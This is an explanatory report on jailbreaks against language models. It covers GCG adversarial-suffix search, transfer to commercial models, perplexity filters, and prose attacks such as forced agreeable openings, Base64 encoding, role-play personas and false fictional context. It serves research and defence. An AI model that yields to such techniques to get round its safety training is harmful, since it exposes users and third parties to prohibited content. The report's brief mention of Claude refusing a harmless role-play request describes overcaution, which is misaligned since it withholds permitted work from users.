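# Jailbreaks and text-based adversarial examples against language models

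## What is a jailbreak, and what does it share with an adversarial image?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, or that gets such content past the filters around the model. Researchers treat jailbreaks as a kind of adversarial example, which is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known adversarial examples are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to mislabel them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem and describes jailbreaking as the form it takes in language models. Jailbreaks and adversarial images also differ in ways that matter later in this report, and understanding those differences requires some idea of what a language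 model does when it answers.

### How a model writes, and how it refuses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its whole job, in the definition that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses, is to take a sequence of tokens and return a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability should sit on "Paris". A program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

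$$p_\theta(a_1,\dots,a_k \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the tokens of the answer, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each factor depends on the prompt and on all earlier tokens of the answer.

Pretraining on Internet text teaches a model to continue text, but not to follow instructions or withhold anything. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual remedies. Instruction tuning trains the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that human raters prefer and discourages those they dislike. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches refusals. It adjusts the model's weights so that, after certain kinds of request, the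 opening tokens of a refusal become very probable and those of an answer very improbable, without adding a separate filter or a list of forbidden topics.

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant whose developer has trained it never to reveal who committed the murder in a detective novel. A customer asks who did it, and the assistant declines. The customer then asks for the judge's sentencing speech from an imagined extra chapter, and the assistant writes a speech that addresses the culprit by name. The model had the name available both times, but the second prompt made a reply containing it the most likely continuation. *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject by Kumari, describes real jailbreaks of this type, in which the user disguises a restricted request as a harmless task and so uses the model's training to be helpful to get around its training to refuse.

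The evidence that safety training suppresses knowledge without deleting it comes largely from people who alter the model itself. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to attackers who extract harmful information by fine-tuning a model (training it a little more) or by pruning it (removing some of its weights). Pruning is the stronger evidence, since removing weights can hardly teach a model something new. *Position* also notes that if a model lacks the knowledge for a dangerous task, a jailbreak cannot extract it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that safety training substantially improves behaviour but does not protect completely, and locates jailbreaks in the gap between the intended policy and what the model does under hostile inputs.

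In the notation above, the attacker's problem is short. *SafeThinker* (2026) poses it as a search for the prompt that makes a harmful continuation most likely:

$$\max_{q}\; p_\theta(a \mid q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in\mathcal{H}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful texts. The formula contains no limit on $q$, and it leaves open who decides what belongs in $\mathcal{H}$. Both gaps are easier to see next to the image version, which has neither.

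### The adversarial image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a label they had chosen. After changes that a viewer can hardly see, AlexNet labelled every picture in one randomly chosen set "ostrich". Other systems were attacked before deep networks were. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces attacks of this general kind back to 1988 and lists adversarial examples against spam filters from 2004, so text was a target well before photographs were.

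The form of the problem that is now standard appears in Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, which breaks a published image defence of that name:

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'),\,y'\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

- $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $x'$ is the altered copy that the attacker is looking for.
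- $F_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $F_\theta(x')$ is its prediction for the altered copy.
- $y'$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, say "ostrich" for a picture of a bus.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that falls as the prediction moves towards $y'$.
- $\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the ceiling on that change.

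In words, the attacker makes "ostrich" as probable as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. This attack is targeted because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the label and minimised the size of the change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that they added a penalty for distance to the loss and varied the balance between the two until they had the closest image that still fooled the classifier.

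The precision of digital images gives one reason for the ceiling. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier ought to give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that. Yet a perturbation with $\epsilon=0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

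Their explanation is that many small changes add up to a large one. Suppose a classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. The attacker raises each value by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at $\epsilon=0.007$ the score shifts by about 1,054 times the average weight. Changing one value by a full unit shifts it by only about one times the average weight. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same method to work.

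Random noise lacks this coordination. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to 0%.

An attacker who can compute gradients needs little computation to find the right direction. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change lowers the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses projected gradient descent, which moves every pixel a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and repeats.

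### Image and text side by side

| | Adversarial image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What may the attacker change? | The pixels of a given image, each by at most $\epsilon$ | The whole message, or a series of messages, in any wording |
| Must the change go unnoticed? | By convention, yes | No |
| What counts as success? | The classifier outputs the wrong label | A judge rules that the output is prohibited content |
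| Are small continuous steps possible? | Yes | No, the attacker must swap whole tokens |

The bound on pixels exists because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for a photograph of a dog, as Rando and colleagues point out, a classifier that now outputs "dog" has made no interesting error. The picture has to remain a cat, and $\epsilon$ is a rough stand-in for that requirement. A refusal policy has no such tie to the input. The bookshop does not want the murderer named in reply to any message at all, so there is no original that the customer's message has to resemble, and no natural unit in which to measure how far it has strayed. (A chat program does keep one thing out of the user's reach. It inserts special tokens that mark who is speaking, and Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch them.)

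Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ordered attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who may make only undetectable changes to a given input to those who may submit any input. A jailbreaker belongs to the last group and is constrained only by what the output must contain. In the formal definition in *SoK* (2026), the attacker transforms a harmful request into a jailbreak prompt, and the judge compares the model's response with the original request, not the transformed one. The attack therefore fails if the response fits the jailbreak prompt but doesn't fulfil the original request.

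When a prompt can contain anything, a user can type out a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues consider this a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful weakness, but they find no universal standard for which prompts count as valid.

A jailbreaker has nobody to hide the attack from, because the person typing the message is the attacker. If the developer runs a separate filter over inputs, the message has to get past that too, but it still doesn't have to fool a person. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that invisibility mattered much even for images. In their example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can evade an automated copyright detector by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen, and his viewers will not mind. They therefore preferred a definition that Goodfellow had helped to write, under which an adversarial example is any input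 an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Jailbreaks meet that definition, but most don't meet the narrower one, which requires a small perturbation of a correctly handled input.

The third row of the table causes the most trouble in practice. A program can check whether a classifier's output equals "ostrich", but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", as Rando and colleagues stress. A developer therefore writes a policy and a judge applies it, so whether an output is a mistake depends on whose policy applies and on what date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such a policy for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. The policy prohibits developing malware but treats reverse-engineering malware as benign. Finding a flaw in someone's software counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily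 find it, and as low-risk if they could. The same answer can thus become more acceptable because a competitor has released a better model, whereas the correct label for a photograph of a bus would not change for such a reason. Anthropic also expects to add and remove items over time. It does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which it publishes anyway, although some people would call that extraction a jailbreak too.

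The last row is about how finely an attacker can adjust the input. A pixel value can move from 0.500 to 0.503, but a token can only be kept or replaced, so search over text needs methods of its own. Carlini and colleagues gave two existing text attacks up to 30 tokens to work with. Neither made Vicuna, a chat model tuned against toxic output, produce the target words more than 8% of the time, while the better attack reached 84% on GPT-2, an older model with no such tuning. The low rate on Vicuna was due to weak search, since the attacks failed even in tests where the researchers had guaranteed that a working input existed. The researchers then turned to open-source models that accept pictures along with text, and easily induced harmful text by adjusting the pixels. The two experiments didn't use identical models, so the comparison is not clean, but it fits the view that early text attacks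 failed because they lacked a good search method, and that the refusals were no more robust than image classifiers had been.

### What the attacker can see and reuse

A threat model states what an attacker wants, sees and can change, and results mean little without one. In a white-box attack, NIST's term for full knowledge of the system, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, specify that this attacker has no access to the parameters, the gradients, the internal representations or the raw scores behind each token. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, and treats white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. It calls everything in between "gray-box",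 such as an attack by someone who knows a model's design but not its weights. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it.

The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is less strict than it sounds, because an input built against one model often works on another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found this in their first experiments. They built adversarial digits against each of six small classifiers and tested them on the other five, which misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. Some pairs showed hardly any transfer, but an attacker needs only one that works well. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes how an attacker can use transfer against a proprietary language model, by optimising an attack on a downloadable model and then submitting exactly the same text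 to the closed one.

Such an attack is far more useful if it is universal. For images, a universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that causes errors on whatever picture the attacker adds it to. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most requests of a given kind, so the attacker does not need a new one for each question. Studies differ on how many requests count as "most". Anthropic treats universality as a matter of degree and counts the distinct tasks on which the same technique works.

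### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that handles someone's email. An attacker sends a message containing text addressed to the assistant, which cannot tell it from a legitimate instruction and passes the user's correspondence to the attacker. Stealth can matter again, since the user might open the same message and notice something odd.

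An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, because the first term describes how the attack reaches the model and the second describes what it achieves. Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets the model past an explicit safety policy. Hidden text on a web page that makes a shopping assistant recommend the wrong kettle is therefore only an injection, but it would also be a jailbreak if it made the assistant write malware against its developer's policy.

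## How can a search algorithm find text that breaks a refusal?

An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel, and has to replace it with a different token. There are far too many possible replacements to try them all. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the attacker may add 20 tokens after a request, there are about $10^{90}$ possible additions. Even changing just one token in an existing 20-token addition gives 639,980 options, each of which takes one run of the model to test. That is too many runs for a search that needs hundreds of such steps.

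A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. The calculation after that step is smooth, so a small change in those numbers produces a small change in the output probabilities. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found it relatively easy to attack a model by adjusting the embeddings directly. This is little use against a public chatbot, which accepts only text, because the adjusted embeddings usually don't correspond to any text.

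Researchers used gradients to choose which tokens to swap. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017 as an attack on text classifiers, represents each position as a list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. It treats these numbers as continuous so that it can compute a gradient, which gives an estimate of the effect of every possible replacement at once. HotFlip then makes the swap with the best estimate. Wallace and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find universal triggers, short token sequences that have the same effect on many different inputs. Some triggers built on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues (2020), uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best.

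Most of the pieces of a jailbreak search thus existed by 2020. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had combined them because researchers were attacking classifiers, where the main concern was keeping the altered text close to the original. As explained earlier, a jailbreaker doesn't have to preserve the original text.

### A test with known answers

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues blamed weak search for the failure of text attacks on Vicuna. Their evidence came from test problems whose solutions they already knew.

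Researchers took text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket if the preceding text opened a square bracket just before the name. This brute-force search found rare outputs, with a probability of about one in a million, along with an input that produced each one. The researchers then ran two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to see whether they could find any input that produced the same output.

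ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Every problem had a solution that the algorithms could have found, so a failed attack was poor evidence that a model was robust. The test used harmless outputs and a model without safety training, so it could not show that Vicuna had similar weak points.

Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept images as well as text. Such a model converts an image into embeddings and feeds them to the language model alongside the text, so an attacker can change the embeddings smoothly by adjusting pixels. The attacks made three such systems produce chosen toxic phrases in 100% of attempts. LLaVA needed only a fifth to a third as much change to the image as the other two. From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might break text-only models too.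 This was uncertain because an image can produce embeddings that no token has.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The better attack appeared the following month, and two of its inventors, Carlini and Nasr, had also worked on the June paper. Zou and colleagues called it greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request as it is and searches for a suffix to put after it. The quantity to minimise is

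$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid q, s)$$

where $q$ is the request, $s$ is the suffix and $t$ is the opening of a compliant answer. For the bookshop assistant, $t$ might be "The murderer is". If the model gives this opening a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero.

Targeting only the opening of the model's response is easier than targeting the whole answer, because the attacker doesn't know the answer in advance and many wordings would be acceptable. Carlini and colleagues had already found that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it, which suggests that a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. The target opening also has to restate the request. If it were only a word of agreement, a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would produce that word without getting the attacker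 an answer.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix, which gives an estimated loss for every possible swap.
2. Keep a shortlist of the most promising tokens at each position.
3. Draw a random sample of single swaps from these shortlists.
4. Run the model on each sampled swap and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

A toy example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Suppose the vocabulary is "lamp", "verse", "seven", "hinge" and "plum", and the suffix is a single token, currently "lamp". The loss is 4.0, so the bookshop assistant has a 1.8% chance of beginning its reply with "The murderer is".

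| Replace "lamp" with | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual loss | Actual probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "verse" | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| "seven" | 2.2 | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| "hinge" | 3.6 | 2.0 | 13.5% |
| "plum" | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.6% |

HotFlip's rule picks "verse", which lowers the probability. With a shortlist of two, GCG runs the model on both "verse" and "seven" and keeps "seven", which raises the probability from 1.8% to 10%. The estimate for "verse" was so inaccurate because a gradient describes the loss for tiny steps away from "lamp", while a swap covers the whole distance at once. The best token, "hinge", was not on the shortlist. GCG is not guaranteed to find the best suffix, and relies on many rounds of modest improvements, with a fresh gradient each time.

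AutoPrompt would also have chosen "seven" here. The two methods differ only when the suffix has several tokens. AutoPrompt then picks one position in advance and tests swaps there, while GCG samples swaps from all positions. This difference matters a lot, though Zou and colleagues expected it to be minor.

### What the 2023 experiments found

In the hardest test, the attacker had to make a model output exact harmful strings, which averaged 16 tokens in length. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with more thorough safety training. AutoPrompt's success rates were 25% and 3%. GBDA and PEZ, which search in continuous space and convert the result to tokens, failed on every string for both models.

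The researchers also built a single suffix against 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. It worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2, so the better search improved results only on the better-defended model. The June conjecture held, at least for these two small models.

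More surprisingly, the suffixes transferred to other models. Zou and colleagues built them on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, then added them to 388 new requests and submitted these to commercial systems whose weights they had never seen. The last column of the table counts a request as a success if at least one of four suffixes worked.

| Model | No attack | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
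|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's running text gives a success rate of 53.6% for GPT-4, not 46.9%. PaLM-2 had eight chances to fail on each prompt, while the GPT and Claude models had one, so its rate isn't directly comparable with theirs. All five systems are long out of date, and Zou and colleagues warned the developers before publishing. The study showed that a purely automatic search on small downloadable models could produce text that broke refusals in much larger products. The success rate on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, apparently because the suffix began to fit the peculiarities of the models it was built on.

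### How dependable is transfer?

Adversarial suffixes transfer to other models less well than the 2023 table suggests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) rebuilt suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, tried them on 13 open models, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Two other chat models, MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, were vulnerable to some of the suffixes. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the average increase was zero.

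The resistant models had all been trained on preferences, meaning judgements about which of several answers is better. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers looked safe when asked directly but broke easily under attack. Building the suffix on a preference-trained model did not help much against that model. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes also did not transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

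This is hard to reconcile with an 84% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since Meade and colleagues used a model to judge the answers instead of checking for certain phrases, and chose a more varied set of requests. (In the original set, 25 requests contained the word "bomb".) Luck in the search also plays a part. Of three suffixes they built using both Llama 2 models together, two produced no harmful answers. They reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

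Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find widely transferable suffixes, not that none exist. This reassures developers only a little, because an attacker can run the search many times and keep the one suffix that works. An average over runs therefore understates what a patient attacker can do.

### Why does a suffix work on a model it was not built on?

Zou and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer better between related models, which could explain why they work on some models and fail on others. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, making it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, the commercial model on which the attacks succeeded most often. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by making similar copies of other models and checking whether attacks on those copies transferred better.

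Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a version of that test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first compared 20 open-weight models, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same prompts as close neighbours in a set of 10,000 harmless prompts. Among very similar models, a jailbreak that was strong on one was always likely to work on the other. Dissimilar models sometimes shared weaknesses too, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

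They then made models more similar by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. In one of three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student now worked better on the teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. For the fixed set of jailbreaks, another possible explanation is that training may have changed which ones count as strong on the student, since a stricter student would leave only the most powerful ones in the sample. But this can't fully explain the improvement, because GCG suffixes built afresh on the trained students also transferred better than suffixes built on the original students.

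Selling access to a closed model carries a risk, because attackers can use its ordinary, harmless answers to build a better model for practicing attacks. Models fine-tuned from a public base are also exposed. *One Leak Away* (2025) used only the internal representations of the base model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen model fine-tuned from it.

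As a second explanation, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argues that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal representations generally cannot. The argument starts from two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so any altered input affects both networks equally. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation, the first network's output shifts by $w\cdot\delta$ but the second's shifts by $w\cdot Q\delta$, which is usually quite different. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network shifts the second's output only about 1.2% as far on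 average, and is as likely to shift it the wrong way as the right way.

Real models do not compute identical functions, so the proof is only an illustration, and the experiments are more persuasive. Attacks made of optimised embeddings broke the models they were built on but had almost no effect on others, even when the embeddings had the same length. Text suffixes did transfer among 16 models that accept both images and text, most readily to models built on the same language model. But a single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests depending on the target, so the theory implies that text attacks can transfer but does not predict which ones will.

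It also explains why two groups had found in 2024 that image jailbreaks did not transfer from one model to another, since images enter these models as embeddings. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found a partial exception in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. An image they optimised against three models also increased unsafe answers from a fourth, LLaVA. Transfer was clear only for LLaVA, which gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of requests even without an attack, compared with 2% to 3% for the others. Images optimised for each model separately succeeded 21% to 48% of the time when the search aimed at one fixed compliant phrase, and 65% to 93% when it aimed at a varied set of them, so models are still easy to attack through images.

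The first two explanations are compatible, even though shared representations cause transfer in one and attacks on representations don't transfer in the other. Angell and colleagues' similarity score depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change it. Two models can therefore organise text in the same way but use different coordinates. In that case, a suffix would work on both models, while an optimised embedding would work on only one.

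Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied how successful suffixes affect a model's internal activity. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models and tested them on requests they had not been built for. For each model they also computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. In three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed the model's activity away from that direction. In the fourth, Vicuna, a better predictor was how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before the suffix was added. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was built for and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

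Ball and colleagues then changed the search to reward this push. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the share of suffix-and-request pairs that succeeded from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. The gain is small, but it is better evidence than the correlations because it comes from an intervention. Most of their data concern transfer between requests on one model. Between models, suffixes built on Llama 3.2 often worked on the less robust Qwen 2.5, and the push again predicted which ones. Too few suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 to show a pattern. The refusal direction therefore describes what a transferable suffix does, but doesn't explain why a separately trained model should react to it the same way. Overlap in training data and in the resulting representations is a more plausible explanation.

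This account may also explain why the Llama 2 suffixes of Meade and colleagues did not transfer even between two versions of the model. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that are stronger on their source model are more likely to transfer, and the suffixes for the larger Llama 2 were weak even on that model.

### Newer models

More recently, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) applied GCG to versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B that can save computing time by answering from a middle layer. The attack was tested on two sets of 50 requests. With all 32 layers in use, it succeeded on 44% and 54% of requests for Llama 2, and on 28% of both sets for Llama 3. When Llama 3 answered from layer 15, the success rates fell to 4% and 2%. This shallow version is also much less capable, scoring 31% on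 a general-knowledge test on which the full model scores 62%, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. The paper describes the underlying models both as safety-aligned and as "pretrained", so it is somewhat unclear how much refusal training the suffixes had to overcome.

The 28% rate on Llama 3 and the 1.4% that Ball and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 measure different things. The 28% comes from suffixes scored on the same requests they were optimised against, while the 1.4% is an average over every pairing of suffix and request, including the ineffective ones.

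We can learn little from any of this work about the leading commercial models of 2026. Researchers studying suffixes still rely on small open-weight models, because the search needs gradients, and they have been slow to update the commercial models they target. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a different optimiser, still used GPT-3.5 to represent proprietary systems two years after Zou and colleagues had attacked it. The search methods continue to change, and researchers now also use AI agents to help design attack algorithms.

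### Gibberish and the perplexity filter

GCG suffixes mostly look like nonsense: fragments of words, stray punctuation, bits of code. Zou and colleagues noticed that a few contained phrases that roughly told the model to begin by agreeing, which is striking in a search that starts from an arbitrary string, but no one would mistake the whole for a normal message. That suggests a cheap defence. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and so can measure how odd a text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

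$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A message's perplexity is 20 if each token has a probability of 1 in 20 given the tokens before it, and 5,000 if each has a probability of 1 in 5,000. A filter can refuse any message whose perplexity is above some threshold. Jain and colleagues (2023) were among the first to try this kind of defence on language models.

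The threshold for a perplexity filter is hard to set. A long ordinary request can dilute a short suffix's effect on the score, so it works better to measure the text in short stretches, but then the filter also blocks harmless users who paste in serial numbers, error logs or text in a rare language. A worse problem is that perplexity measures how unusual text is, and a harmful request need not be unusual. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about detectors for this reason. In image recognition, attackers had beaten every such detector by searching for inputs that fooled both the detector and the classifier. An attacker can do the same with text by including fluency in the search objective.

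Liu and colleagues presented AutoDAN in 2024, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines and rewrites readable prompts and keeps the variants that work best. Perplexity filters still catch raw GCG output, so they help against someone who copies an old suffix from the Internet. But they miss jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, because the perplexity of those prompts is normal.

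## Why do jailbreaks written in ordinary language work?

The jailbreaks that spread on social media after ChatGPT's release were written in readable prose by people with no access to the model's gradients. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that such prompts exploit two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much of the later literature starts from these two ideas.

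### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means doing badly at the other two. In one attack that Wei and colleagues tested, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal is then very unlikely, because refusals rarely follow warm agreement in pretraining text. The attacker requests this opening directly instead of searching for a suffix that produces it, as GCG does. A related attack forbids the wording that refusals normally use.

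Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Large models learn to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, from text on the Internet. Safety training probably contains no harmful requests in Base64, so the model can understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

If a jailbreak works because the model's objectives compete, a similar prompt that creates no conflict should fail. If it works because safety training hasn't generalised to unusual inputs, it should work only on models that can understand those inputs, so a more capable model could be easier to break.

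Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests. Half the requests came from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, and half were adapted from Anthropic's tests. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a successful jailbreak, whatever its quality.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The bare request | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
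| Asks for a plain greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Reverses those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |

The first prediction held on GPT-4, though 22% of 32 requests is only seven. The second prediction also held. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was safer than GPT-4 here only because it couldn't decode the Base64 requests. It gave a harmful answer to 3% of them, and 91% of its answers were too confused or off-topic to classify.

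No single technique worked on most requests, but combinations did. On 317 new requests, the best combinations also succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that combining techniques takes the prompt further from anything in the safety data, so techniques that a model resists one at a time may succeed together.

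Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not remove either weakness, because the conflict comes from what training rewards and safety training has to cover every new ability a model gains. Their evidence is indirect, since they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two weaknesses as a hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood.

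### Role-play and false context

In a role-play attack, the user tells the model to play a character who never refuses and gives detailed rules for how the character talks. Refusing would break many instructions at once, so Wei and colleagues attribute these attacks to competing objectives. False context works similarly. The user claims a respectable purpose, such as teaching or research, which strengthens the model's tendency to help. The bookshop customer who asked for a sentencing speech used a fictional context of this kind.

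The most popular role-play prompt of April 2023 worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. The training was too broad, because Claude also refused a harmless request that used the same role-play prompt. It also did not protect Claude from the other attacks.

Other developers seem to have followed. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 attacks on six models with 100 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful on a request if any of a fixed number of attempts worked. Three well-known personas succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests for the old open model Vicuna, but on 0% for GPT-4o and at most 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the request alone the same number of times worked better, succeeding on 7% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. A famous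 persona now makes a refusal more likely, presumably because safety training includes it.

### Encodings, less-used languages and disguised tasks

Mismatched generalisation best explains attacks that change the form of a request. A user can encode the request, translate it into a language that is rare in safety data, split up its sensitive words, or hide it inside another task such as completing a program. The model has to work out the original request to respond to it, and it can often answer without the refusal that a plain request would have triggered.

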